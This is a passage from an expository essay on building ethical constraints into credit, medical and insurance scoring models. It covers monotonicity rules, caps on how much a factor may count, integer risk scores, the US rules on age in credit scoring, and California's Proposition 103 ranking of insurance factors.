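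f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ00 + x₁(1 − x₂)θ10 + (1 − x₁)x₂θ01 + x₁x₂θ11.

The four weights add up to 1, and a corner's weight grows as the applicant gets closer to it. Differentiating with respect to the first input gives

∂f/∂x₁ = (1 − x₂)(θ10 − θ00) + x₂(θ11 − θ01).

This slope is a weighted average of two differences, θ10 − θ00 and θ11 − θ01, with weights that are never negative. If neither difference is negative, the slope can't be negative anywhere. The slope equals the first difference when x₂ is 0 and the second when x₂ is 1, so if either difference is negative, the score falls as the first input rises along that edge of the square. Raising the first input therefore never lowers any applicant's score if and only if θ10 ≥ θ00 and θ11 ≥ θ01.

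Suppose the lender's x₁ is missed payments, from none to six, and x₂ is income, from the lowest in the file to the highest. Training without a constraint produces these estimated chances of default:

| | Lowest income (x₂ = 0) | Highest income (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments (x₁ = 0) | θ00 = 0.15 | θ01 = 0.04 |
| Six missed payments (x₁ = 1) | θ10 = 0.50 | θ11 = 0 |

The zero comes from three high earners who missed six payments and then repaid their loans. The slope is 0.35 − 0.39x₂, which turns negative once x₂ passes about 0.9, so each missed payment makes an applicant near the top of the income scale look safer. An auditor who tested only applicants with middling incomes would find nothing wrong.

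Suppose the analyst now adds the constraint θ11 ≥ θ01. For simplicity, assume that every past borrower sits exactly at a corner and that 12 of the 300 high earners with no missed payments defaulted. Under squared loss, the best fit that satisfies the constraint gives both high-income corners their combined default rate, 12 out of 303, or 0.0396. The three lucky borrowers no longer determine the late payers' estimate by themselves. But the estimate for the prompt payers, whose good conduct the rule protects, falls only from 0.04 to 0.0396, so the rule works almost entirely by removing the late payers' advantage. If high earners who miss payments really are just forgetful, the lender has also discarded accurate information.

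The same function can take the form a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂, where a₁ is θ10 − θ00 and a₁ + a₃ is θ11 − θ01. Gupta and colleagues point out that forbidding negative coefficients is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. It would exclude any model in which missed payments matter less at higher incomes, since a₃ is then negative. Constraining the corner values instead avoids this, and a loan officer can read each corner value as the score of a particular kind of applicant.

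The number of corners doubles with each input. Sixteen inputs, the most in Gupta and colleagues' case studies, give 65,536 corners, so a direction rule for one input requires 32,768 comparisons. The researchers also pass each input through its own curve before it reaches the lattice, so that the first missed payment can matter more than the fifth. If that curve also never reverses direction, the guarantee holds for the whole model.

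### Trees and neural networks

Credit analysts also use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort applicants into leaves, and each leaf holds a number. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so it is enough to make each tree monotone. This is easy when a tree has only one question, but in deeper trees a later question can reverse the effect of an earlier one. Gupta and colleagues note that checking whether such a tree is monotone requires comparing all pairs of leaves. One early method trained many trees on random subsets of the data and picked one that happened to be monotone.

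*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how three widely used libraries enforce a fixed direction. XGBoost and LightGBM reject questions that would put the branches in the wrong order, and limit the values of the leaves below. If every leaf on the "fewer missed payments" side must stay under 0.12 and every leaf on the other side above it, no later question can reverse the two sides. CatBoost uses symmetric trees and adjusts the leaf values after each round.

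Koklev also measured how much the constraints reduced accuracy, by training constrained and unconstrained versions of each model on the same data. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The ranges cover the three libraries.

| Data | Inputs constrained | Training cases | Relative loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
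| Lending Club loans | 3 of 8 | 829,347 | 0 to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 105,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 21,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| German consumer credit | 4 of 20 | 700 | −0.5 to 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 7,352 | 2.0 to 2.9% |

The German results come from only 300 test cases, so they are too noisy to show whether the constraints helped or hurt performance. The Polish models' predictions worsened more than the AUC suggests, with their mean squared error rising by about 13%. For large consumer portfolios, though, adding a few constraints barely reduced performance.

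These results probably understate how much ethical constraints in general worsen a model's predictions. Koklev constrained an input only where economic reasoning gave a clear direction and the training data supported it. That is a fair test of rules like "never reward a missed payment", but a rule that favours the less fortunate against the trend in the data could worsen predictions much more.

A neural network computes weighted sums and passes each through a fixed curve, called an activation, layer after layer. If no weight is negative and no activation curve falls, the output can't fall when an input rises. Designs in the style of *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* can apply such rules to only some of the inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises one by Runje and Shankaranarayana, in which the analyst labels each input 1, −1 or 0. The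 lender might label missed payments 1, income −1 and postcode 0. The first layer's weights must then be positive for missed payments and negative for income, with no restriction for postcode. All later layers use only non-negative weights.

ReLU, the popular choice of activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that ReLU with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. For the lender, each further missed payment would have to add at least as much risk as the one before, so the network could not learn a pattern in which the first missed payment accounts for most of the added risk. Older designs avoided this problem with S-shaped activations, which flatten out at both ends and make training slow.

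Sartor and colleagues prove that the S-shape is unnecessary. If the layers alternate between activations that flatten on the left and activations that flatten on the right, three hidden layers can fit any finite monotone set of points. They also prove that four ReLU layers with non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, although the same network with non-negative weights cannot. Each layer of non-positive weights reverses the sign, which switches the side on which the activation is flat, and the reversals cancel in pairs. Their practical version chooses the activation according to each weight's sign, so the weights can be trained without restrictions.

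Other methods leave the network's design unchanged and penalise violations during training. The penalty usually applies at the training cases, so it has the least effect where cases are scarce, which is where models tend to get the direction wrong. An analyst can then use a solver to search for remaining violations and certify the network if none exist, but Sartor and colleagues warn that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

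### Wang and Gupta's three tests

Wang and Gupta used a simpler model for their own experiments. It adds up one curve per input, each made of straight segments between 20 points. The direction rule holds for an input if the values never fall from one point to the next. They chose this model to show that even a simple one breaks ethical rules unless it is constrained to follow them.

On the law school data, the constraints prevented a higher grade average or a higher LSAT score from ever counting against a student. Test accuracy was 94.97% with the constraints and 94.89% without. Accuracy is almost useless here for judging whether the constraints made predictions worse, because 94.86% of the students in the data passed the bar exam, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do about as well. The map of scores is better evidence, since it shows that the reversals disappeared.

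The credit card data covered 30,000 people in Taiwan. With two inputs, marital status and one month's repayment record, a direction rule on repayment raised test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60%. With all 24 inputs and a rule on each of the six monthly repayment records, accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, or roughly 70 more mistakes among 6,000 test cases. Wang and Gupta attributed the drop to random variation in the sample, since accuracy on the training data had barely changed. Koklev's later results on the same data make that explanation less convincing. Constraints slightly reduced AUC in all three boosting libraries, by margins too consistent to be chance, though he constrained more inputs and used different models.

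Wang and Gupta used their third data set to test the principle of favouring the less fortunate. It held 619,327 proposals from teachers on DonorsChoose.org, a site where donors pay for school projects. The models predicted whether the site had classed a project as "exciting", a label that depended partly on full funding and that only 5.91% of the projects had. An unconstrained model with two inputs, the school's poverty level and the number of students a project would reach, gave projects at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than projects at less poor schools, whatever the number of students. It also scored projects for 30 to 100 students above larger ones. Wang and Gupta then required that neither greater poverty nor a larger number of students ever lower the score. The AUC went from 0.517 to 0.518 with two inputs and stayed at 0.746 with 28. The two-input models were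 barely better than random guessing, which gives 0.5, so they are a poor test of the rule's effect on accuracy, but the 28-input result suggests that the rule did little harm to it.

### When a direction rule helps a group

Favouring poorer schools one by one might be expected to raise their average as well. Wang and Gupta examine when it does, using a condition they call one-sided statistical parity, which holds if poorer groups score at least as high on average as richer ones. Their main theorem covers a score that is never negative and never lower for a poorer student than for a richer one with the same other inputs x. If no value of x is more than C times as common among richer students as among poorer ones, then

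average score of richer students ≤ C × average score of poorer students.

The first step of the proof gives each richer student the score that a poorer student with the same x would get. Under the direction rule, this cannot lower the richer group's average. The second step replaces the richer group's mix of x values with the poorer group's. Since no value of x is more than C times as common among richer students as among poorer ones, this divides the average by at most C.

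Suppose x records whether a student does many extracurricular activities, and that 60% of richer students and 20% of poorer ones do, so C is 3. A college that scores students with many activities 0.9 and all others 0.1, whatever their background, obeys the weak direction rule. Its richer applicants average 0.58 and its poorer ones 0.26, a ratio of about 2.2, which the theorem allows. The theorem guarantees parity only when C is at its minimum of 1, which requires the two groups to have the same mix of x. If richer students have some value of x that no poorer student has, the theorem gives no guarantee.

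Wang and Gupta also prove that replacing a finished model with the nearest monotone one cannot increase the average parity violation. The average is taken over neighbouring groups, and the terms for the middle groups cancel, so the result concerns only the gap between the richest group and the poorest. Other gaps can widen, and in one of their counterexamples the largest gap between two groups grows from 0.85 to 1.2. The theorem also applies only to correcting a finished model, whereas in their experiments they trained the constrained model from the start.

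Similar bounds hold for yes-or-no decisions, both overall and among people who would turn out well. In the DonorsChoose experiment with two inputs, a richer group's rate of positive predictions exceeded a poorer group's by at most 0.70 percentage points without the direction rule and 0.02 with it. With 28 inputs, the figures were 0.75 and 0.26. Both gaps were tiny even without the rule, so the experiment can't show how much the rule would reduce a large one.

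Equal averages across groups do not guarantee the direction in which a factor counts. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it, where men and women have the same distribution of heights. The team accepts both sexes at the same rate, but at any given height it accepts everyone of one sex and no one of the other.

### The limits of "all else equal"

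Suppose a lender scores creditworthiness, so that higher is better, as

0.5 × years of credit history − 0.1 × income band.

Moving down an income band raises every applicant's score by 0.1, so the formula favours the less fortunate as the constraint requires, even in its strict version. It can still score a richer applicant much higher than a poorer one. A person in band 1 with no credit history scores −0.1, while a person in band 3 with two years of history scores 1.0 − 0.3, or 0.7.

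The rule compares the band 1 applicant with somebody in band 3 who also has no credit history, and such people may be rare. Being two bands lower gives her 0.2 points, which is less than she would get from five months of credit history. If people in band 1 typically have a year less history than people in band 3, they score lower on average, even though each of them scores higher than an otherwise identical applicant in band 3. The lender could increase the income weight, but the constraint doesn't require it to, because it fixes only the sign of the effect and the size is estimated from the data.

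The Taiwanese data record how late each person was in each of six consecutive months. Nobody can be four months behind in June after being fully up to date in May, so changing one month while holding the others fixed can describe a borrower who could not exist. The rule makes more sense when it constrains all six months together. Then, if one person was at least as late as another in every month and they match on everything else, the model cannot rate the first as safer.

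That protection can fail if the lender leaves a related input unconstrained. For example, the lender might also record late fees without fixing the direction in which they may count. A missed payment brings a fee, and if the model has learned to raise scores for late fees, missing a payment could still improve someone's score. Wang and Gupta warn that the method works fully only if the analyst identifies and constrains every relevant input. They add that it doesn't apply directly to inputs with no natural order, such as addresses, photographs and voice recordings.

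### Age in American credit scoring

American law has a rule of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but makes an exception for statistically sound scoring systems. In the text reproduced by OpenJurist, such a system may use age as long as an elderly applicant's age does not receive "a negative factor or value". Regulation B, which implements the act, repeats this condition. The official commentary, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current text of *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, applies it to applicants aged 62 or over. If a lender awards points by age category, these applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger category. Lenders may also favour them.

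Written as a formula for points s, where x is everything else about the applicant, the commentary requires

s(x, a) ≥ s(x, b) whenever a ≥ 62 and b < 62.

This requirement is weaker than monotonicity in age. A lender could award 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points to those aged 30 to 45, and 20 points to those aged 46 to 61, as long as everyone aged 62 or older gets at least 25. A monotonicity constraint would forbid the drop from 25 to 20. A 22-year-old gets no protection, so the scoring system may lower her score for her age as far as the statistics support.

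Lenders can also use separate scorecards for different ages. The commentary describes one card for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Under the commentary, this system does not score age, because the card that includes the elderly covers a wide age range. A 65-year-old could score lower than a 25-year-old with an identical file, because the two cards weight the same facts differently. A monotonicity test of the combined system would find a violation, even though the lender had complied with the regulation. If the elderly had their own card covering a narrow age range, the system would count as scoring age and the ban would apply.

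The ban on a negative value applies only to scoring systems. A loan officer who decides by judgment may not refuse someone simply for being 60, but may consider how long the applicant has until retirement, or whether a loan will outlast the applicant's life expectancy when the property might not cover the debt. Age can therefore legitimately count against an applicant when it bears on a particular loan. A separate provision stops lenders from discounting income because it comes from a pension, which closes off one way a model could give older people lower scores without using their age.

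The federal regulation now restricts other such routes much less than it did. On 22 April 2026 the bureau issued amendments that, according to the summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The commentary now treats neutral criteria as discriminatory only where they act as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to help or harm a protected group. Two organisations sued on 29 October to restore the effects test and two other protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. The age-scoring rule is still in force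 and is not in dispute. An elderly applicant can therefore insist that a scoring system not count her age against her, but under the amended regulation she has little recourse if it relies on something else that happens to be common among old people.

### Is a direction rule a side constraint?

Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological. The most demanding version of that idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who, by executing one innocent person, could prevent a riot that will kill ten innocent people. If respecting rights were a goal, the sheriff should carry out the execution to minimise violations, but rights as side constraints forbid it.

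To be a side constraint in this sense, a direction rule would have to limit the lender's own conduct instead of setting a goal, although it appears to be a rule about a mathematical function. It would also have to protect each person separately and hold regardless of the consequences.

A hard constraint does limit the lender's own conduct in the required way. Suppose a rival's model often rewards missed payments, and the lender could win the rival's customers with a more accurate model that occasionally does the same. Using that model would reduce the number of such reversals across the market, but the constraint forbids it because the lender's own model must never reward missed payments, whatever the rival does. A penalty that adds up reversals and trades them against accuracy instead treats having fewer reversals as a goal.

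The constraint also resembles Nozick's side constraints fairly closely in protecting each person separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick grounded side constraints in the fact that people lead separate lives, so that a gain to one does not make up for a sacrifice by another. An unconstrained model can score a borrower worse for paying promptly because the resulting curve fits other borrowers better, which sacrifices her interests for a lower average loss. The resemblance is imperfect because the constraint protects her only by comparison with an imaginary twin who paid less promptly. The lender can satisfy it by making the twin's score worse, as in the lattice example, without improving hers.

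It is more doubtful that a moral rule should hold whatever the consequences. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People may have a claim against bearing burdens for others without that claim outweighing every benefit. Nozick himself left open an exception for catastrophes, and at one point allowed people to cross others' moral boundaries if they paid compensation. A penalty weighted by λ also permits violations, but it enters only the analyst's calculation, and the applicant who suffers the reversal receives nothing. Wang and Gupta appeal to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which can give way to weightier ones, so their mathematical constraint is stricter than the duties they cite to support it.

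The objection about functions is that deontology concerns acts, and a function doesn't act. In *Bounded Morality*, for instance, rules restrict which interventions an agent may choose, and must hold at each moment of a plan. A monotone score is only a relation between numbers. A lender could compute one and then refuse the safest applicants because they pay too little interest, so an extra missed payment might get someone a loan. The natural reply is that choosing and using a model are acts by the lender. "Never decide by a model that rewards missed payments" is a rule about conduct, and the inequality is a test of whether the lender has kept it. That reply seems right, but it places the duty on the lender rather than the model, and the duty has to cover the decision as well as the score.

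The constraint resembles Nozick's rights more in form than in content. His rights protect people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. A lender that refuses someone a loan for a silly reason keeps its own money and violates none of them. Favouring the less fortunate is even further from his view, since he rejected imposing sacrifices on people to improve a distribution. The weak form of the rule, that poverty must never count against anyone, at least resembles a prohibition. The strict form requires the decision-maker to give poorer people an advantage, and anyone who calls that a duty needs a different deontological theory.

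Direction rules can always be satisfied together, because a model that gives every case the same score satisfies them all. By contrast, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) notes that when duties conflict in ordinary life, people have to work out which binds most strictly, and that computer scientists can find that no system satisfies all of their safety constraints at once. An emergency room can require that, other things equal, sicker patients never rank lower and patients who have waited longer never rank lower. These rules don't determine whether a very sick patient who has just arrived goes ahead of a less sick one who has waited four hours. That is decided in training, by whichever order best fits the past cases.

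## Limiting how much a factor may count

A lender that also wants to cap a factor's effect, as in the earlier example of a limit on postcode, has to choose how to measure that effect, because the obvious measures give different results.

### Three meanings of weight

Suppose a lender's score adds 0.05 for each missed payment and 0.06 if the applicant lives in a high-default postcode. One applicant in 100 has missed six payments and the rest have missed none. Half of all applicants live in high-default postcodes, and missed payments are equally common everywhere.

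| Measure of weight | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (the multiplier in the formula) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Share of the variance of scores | about 50% | about 50% |
| Most it can move one person's score | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Missed payments and postcode contribute equally to it, but missed payments can move one person's score five times as far as postcode can.

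A lender can get around a cap on a coefficient by changing the units. If it records lateness in days and counts each missed payment as 30 days, the coefficient falls from 0.05 to about 0.0017 and nobody's score changes. Standardising the inputs, which means measuring them in standard deviations from their average, prevents this. It still doesn't limit how much the factor can count for unusual people, such as the applicant with six missed payments, who is about ten standard deviations above the average.

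Capping a factor's share of the variance doesn't protect individuals either. A factor that adds 0.5 to the score of one applicant in 10,000 would account for less than 2% of the variance in this example. Capping how far postcode can move any score does protect every applicant, but postcode could still account for nearly all the variance if the other inputs hardly moved the scores.

### Where the limited influence goes

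When inputs are correlated, capping one also changes what the model learns about the others. Let x₁ be missed payments and x₂ the default rate of the applicant's postcode, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.5. The true risk, on a standardised scale, is

risk = 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂.

The lender caps the coefficient on postcode at 0.1 and refits the model by least squares. Without the cap the coefficient would be 0.4, so the refitted coefficient is exactly 0.1. The refit then sets b₁, the coefficient on missed payments, to preserve the overall association between missed payments and risk, which is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. So b₁ + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and b₁ rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

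| Method | Coefficient on x₁ | Coefficient on x₂ | Average rise in score per unit of x₂ | Mean squared distance from true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Cap x₂ and refit | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.0675 |
| Cap x₂ and keep x₁ at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The fourth column includes postcode's influence through missed payments, since people whose postcode is one unit riskier average half a unit higher on missed payments. The cap alone would lower the figure in that column by 0.30, but refitting adds back 0.075. This is a quarter of the reduction, and that fraction is the square of the correlation, as it was for a banned input.

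This disadvantages someone with many missed payments who lives in an average postcode. If she is one unit above average on missed payments, her score rises from 0.30 to 0.45, although neither her conduct nor her address has changed. The lender can prevent this by holding the coefficient on missed payments at 0.30 and accepting less accurate scores. A lender that capped postcode because it wants to judge people by their conduct might welcome the extra weight on missed payments, but it would still be overstating how much can be inferred from them.

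### Scores made of small whole numbers

Doctors have long used models with small weights because they add up the scores by hand. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the points without fitting them to data.

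Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, presented a method called SLIM that learns such points from past cases. It solves

minimise (share of cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of inputs used) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring signs), subject to λ ∈ L.

Here λ is the list of points and L is the set of lists the analyst allows, such as all lists of whole numbers from −10 to 10. C₀ is the most accuracy the method will give up to remove one input. ε is so small that it only breaks ties, for instance by choosing points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2.

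The hard limits go into L. A lender could allow only zero or positive points for missed payments, restrict the points for postcode to between −1 and 1, and permit at most five inputs. Because C₀ is a penalty and L is a constraint, the analyst can combine a mild preference for short scores with an absolute limit on postcode.

SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes a later version, RiskSLIM, that estimates a probability. RiskSLIM replaces the share of misclassified cases with the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−ys)), where s is a person's total points including a fixed starting value, and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it didn't. The estimated risk is 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

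Under this formula each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Ustun and Rudin's experiments allowed up to five points for an input, enough to multiply the odds by about 148. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, a 2025 survey, explains that points are bounded because small whole numbers are easier to add. A lender that objects to postcode on ethical grounds would therefore need a much tighter limit than the usual one.

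A constraint would also need to limit the whole factor, not just each line of the scorecard. Ustun and Rudin's score for predicting whether released prisoners will be arrested again adds one point for young adults up to 24 and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. Each line is worth only one point, but age can change the score by two, which is enough to raise a predicted chance of arrest from 27% to 73%.

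### What an optimality certificate adds

The traditional way to build a points score is to fit an ordinary regression and round its coefficients, but rounding can make the predictions much worse. In one of Ustun and Rudin's tests, on a bank's telemarketing records, rounding turned every coefficient except the starting value into zero, so the score gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account.

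RiskSLIM searches the permitted whole numbers directly. It repeatedly splits the set of possible scores into regions and calculates a lower bound on the objective (the loss plus the penalty) in each region. If a region's lower bound is no better than the best score found so far, the search discards the whole region. The remaining uncertainty is the optimality gap,

(V − Vmin)/V,

where V is the objective of the best score found and Vmin is the lowest value that any permitted score could still have. A gap of zero certifies that no permitted score does better on the training data. After at most 20 minutes on each of six public data sets, with a limit of five inputs, the gap was zero on two and 27.8% on the worst, a collection of spam emails.

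Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM with Massachusetts General Hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would have a seizure within 24 hours. They had 5,427 brain recordings from 41 hospitals and 87 possible inputs. The doctors wanted at most four inputs, restricted which ones could appear together, and required that known risk factors, such as earlier seizures, never lower the estimate. RiskSLIM found a score with an optimality gap of zero and a test AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, of 0.801. The researchers also trained 33,000 models using rounding and adjustment, and the best resulting score that met the same requirements had an AUC of about 0.75.

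An ordinary regression with 29 inputs and none of the limits had an AUC of 0.844. Adding only the direction rules did not lower it (0.845), but when the researchers also limited the regression to four inputs, its AUC fell to 0.742. A hospital with only that result would have attributed a loss of about 0.10 to its limit on inputs, although a better search method, RiskSLIM, met every requirement with a loss of about 0.04. The exact differences are uncertain, since RiskSLIM's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 across the five test splits. The doctors also considered a five-input score with an AUC of 0.816 but judged that the extra input would take too long to check.

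The certificate is useful in arguments about what is lost by imposing a limit, but it has no bearing on whether the limit is fair. Limiting the number of inputs can also increase the weight of those that remain, for the same reason that b₁ rose to 0.45.

Newer methods mostly aim for shorter or more useful scores. The method in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) needed 60% fewer rules on classification tasks than AutoScore, which is often used for comparison. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains whole-number scores to be useful at chosen decision thresholds and lets the analyst fix a coefficient's sign. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) limits the number of questions the user must answer, so several lines about age count as one question. This limits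 the number of factors, but not how many points a factor can add across its lines. Some points systems don't limit size at all. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that AutoScore's totals can grow large.

### Curves that an expert can edit

An additive model, the kind Wang and Gupta used in their experiments, lets the analyst limit a factor more flexibly. It calculates a score by adding the value from each input's curve to a starting value. An input can change anyone's score by at most the distance between the highest and lowest points of its curve, which a loan officer can read off a chart. To cap the effect of postcode at 0.02, the lender compresses its curve until that distance is 0.02.

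GAM Changer is a tool for making such changes by hand. The 2021 paper *GAM Changer*, by Wang, Kale and colleagues, shows doctors using it to edit a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The doctors expected risk to increase gradually from age 81 to 87, so they replaced that part of the fitted curve with a smooth rise. The tool immediately recalculates the model's performance and shows which kinds of patient the edit affects. It also records each edit so that users can explain their reasons and reverse it later. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on GAM Changer, says the tool is meant to align models with users' knowledge and values.

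Editing a model to match medical knowledge can require different changes from editing it to match values. A dip in the risk curve at age 85 might be noise, but it might also reflect more intensive hospital treatment of the oldest patients. In that case, smoothing out the dip would make the curve a better description of the disease but a less accurate predictor of deaths. An expert who is sure that risk rises with age could make this mistake.

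Editing one curve also leaves the others unchanged. In the two-input example, this method keeps the coefficient on missed payments at 0.30, so none of postcode's influence returns through missed payments, but the error is 0.09 instead of 0.0675. If an edit raises more scores than it lowers, the average prediction will stop matching the average outcome unless the analyst adjusts the starting value b.

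Displaying overall accuracy gives little protection against a prejudiced editor, because errors on a small group barely affect the average. A record of the edits is a better safeguard if someone other than the editor reads it.

### California's ranking of insurance factors

California has tried to control the weight of factors across an entire market. In the 1980s, car insurance in South Central Los Angeles cost two to three times as much as in other parts of the state, and good drivers in Los Angeles often paid more than bad drivers elsewhere. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to set car premiums using these factors "in decreasing order of importance":

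1. the driver's safety record;
2. miles driven each year;
3. years of driving experience;
4. other factors that the insurance commissioner approves as substantially related to the risk of loss.

The California Court of Appeal observed in *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000) that this may be the only such statute in the country to mention the importance and weight of factors. The proposition didn't specify how to measure either.

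An insurer starts with a base premium and multiplies it by a number for each factor, called a relativity. With a base of $800 and mileage relativities of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, high-mileage drivers pay $1,200, average drivers $800 and low-mileage drivers $400. In *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, written for the state's insurance department, Hunstad (1995) compared ways to measure how much a factor counts. They included regression weights, the difference between the highest and lowest relativities, and the average difference between the relativities of neighbouring categories. Hunstad warned that an insurer could manipulate the last measure by creating a category that contained almost nobody.

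Regulators chose the factor's average effect on premiums, in dollars. If a factor raises one customer's premium by $75 and lowers two others' by $50 and $25, its weight is 50. The current formula, in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8*, is

weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B,

where Rᵢ is the relativity of category i, R is the average relativity, Eᵢ is the share of insured vehicles in the category and B is the base premium.

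This measure counts every dollar equally, but it doesn't cap what one driver pays for a factor. Suppose the base premium is $800, and a factor has a relativity of 1.99 for one driver in 100 and 0.99 for the rest. That driver pays $800 more than the others, but the factor has a weight of only about 16. A factor that raises half of all premiums by 5% and lowers the other half by 5% has a weight of 40, although nobody pays more than $80 extra.

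The order in which insurers estimate the relativities also affects the results. *Section 2632.7* of the California Code of Regulations requires them to analyse safety record first, then mileage, then experience, each time removing the variation in losses that earlier factors have explained. Where factors overlap, the earlier one is credited with the variation that both could explain. In the two-input example, this procedure gives missed payments a coefficient of 0.5 and postcode 0.3, which reverses their true order before any cap applies.

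### How insurers comply

Under the 1996 regulations, insurers had to give each mandatory factor more weight than the average of the optional ones. State Farm, the state's largest car insurer, met this test with the following weights for liability cover:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety record | 20.65 |
| Mileage | 13.64 |
| Driving experience | 10.51 |
| Territory | 34.60 |
| Gender and marital status | 25.10 |
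| Average of all ten optional factors | 9.82 |

The plan gave more weight to where customers lived than to how safely they drove, although the state's voters had been promised the opposite. It passed only because several optional factors had very little weight. Without the four weakest, the average of the other six would have been about 15.8 and the plan would have failed. An insurer could therefore comply by adding trivial factors. The court still upheld the averaging rule in 2000, reasoning that the statute's requirements might conflict and that there might be no single correct interpretation.

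In 2006 the state closed this gap by requiring every optional factor to weigh less than each mandatory one. Unlike earlier regulations, the rule doesn't limit the combined weight of the optional factors. Ten optional factors, each slightly weaker than driving experience, could together outweigh the driver's record several times over.

An insurer whose factors are in the wrong order must correct them with the formula

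new relativity = (old relativity − average) × correction factor + average.

A correction factor below 1 moves relativities towards the average, which insurers call tempering, and one above 1 spreads them out, which they call pumping. In the mileage example, a correction factor of 0.4 turns relativities of 1.5 and 0.5 into 1.2 and 0.8. With one high-mileage driver, one low-mileage driver and two average ones, the weight falls from 200 to 80.

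To put safety record above territory, the insurer may either reduce the effect of territory or exaggerate the effect of safety record. Only reducing the effect of territory lowers anyone's territorial surcharge. The regulations limit exaggeration by forbidding a corrected factor's weight from exceeding the next factor's by more than 0.25, so a factor can count as "more important" because of an average difference of 25 cents.

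Hunstad simulated compliance using records of about nine million customers, before the state had settled on its rules. None of the insurers had the factors in the required order. Mileage needed the largest changes, with its weight rising by 173% to 2,123%. Even so, most customers' premiums for six months of bodily injury cover would change by less than $30. About 4% would pay at least $100 more, and about 4% at least $100 less. The changes were small partly because Hunstad assumed that territory would count as two factors, the frequency and the severity of claims, each with a lower weight than territory as a whole.

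### The dispute over California's rules

Insurers argue that premiums should follow expected losses. In the court case, a State Farm actuary testified that a stricter ranking would raise premiums by at least 10% in most counties and lower them by that much in at most three. Rich drivers in Beverly Hills would gain as much as poor drivers in central Los Angeles, while poor rural drivers would pay more. Before the 2006 change, the head of an insurers' association cited an estimate that 61% of drivers would pay more, according to Insurance Journal's *Garamendi’s proposed auto rate regs will likely cause rate hikes* (2006). That figure counts a $1 increase the same as a $500 one, so it is weak evidence of serious harm. The Beverly Hills argument is stronger, because a limit on territory helps people according to where they live, whether or not they are poor.

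John Garamendi, the insurance commissioner who introduced the 2006 rules, replied that good drivers deserve to be judged more by how they drive (Insurance Journal, 2006). Birny Birnbaum, the consumer advocates' expert in the court case, argued that a factor remains related to risk even after an insurer adjusts its relativities, and that deciding which factors should weigh most is a public policy decision. State Farm's actuary conceded that the company sometimes departed from costs to spare many customers a sharp increase. That concession weakens the claim that any departure from expected losses is unfair, but it doesn't establish that this one is fair.

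The two sides also disagree about whether the law saved money. Consumer Watchdog, the group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, credits the law with saving motorists over $100 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* calculates that Californians would have saved nearly $25 billion without it. The paper objects that the other side's method projects premiums from earlier premiums, and it compares premiums with insured losses instead. Both totals cover the whole law, including state approval of rates, so neither is evidence about the ranking of factors. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the ranking mainly changes which drivers pay more.

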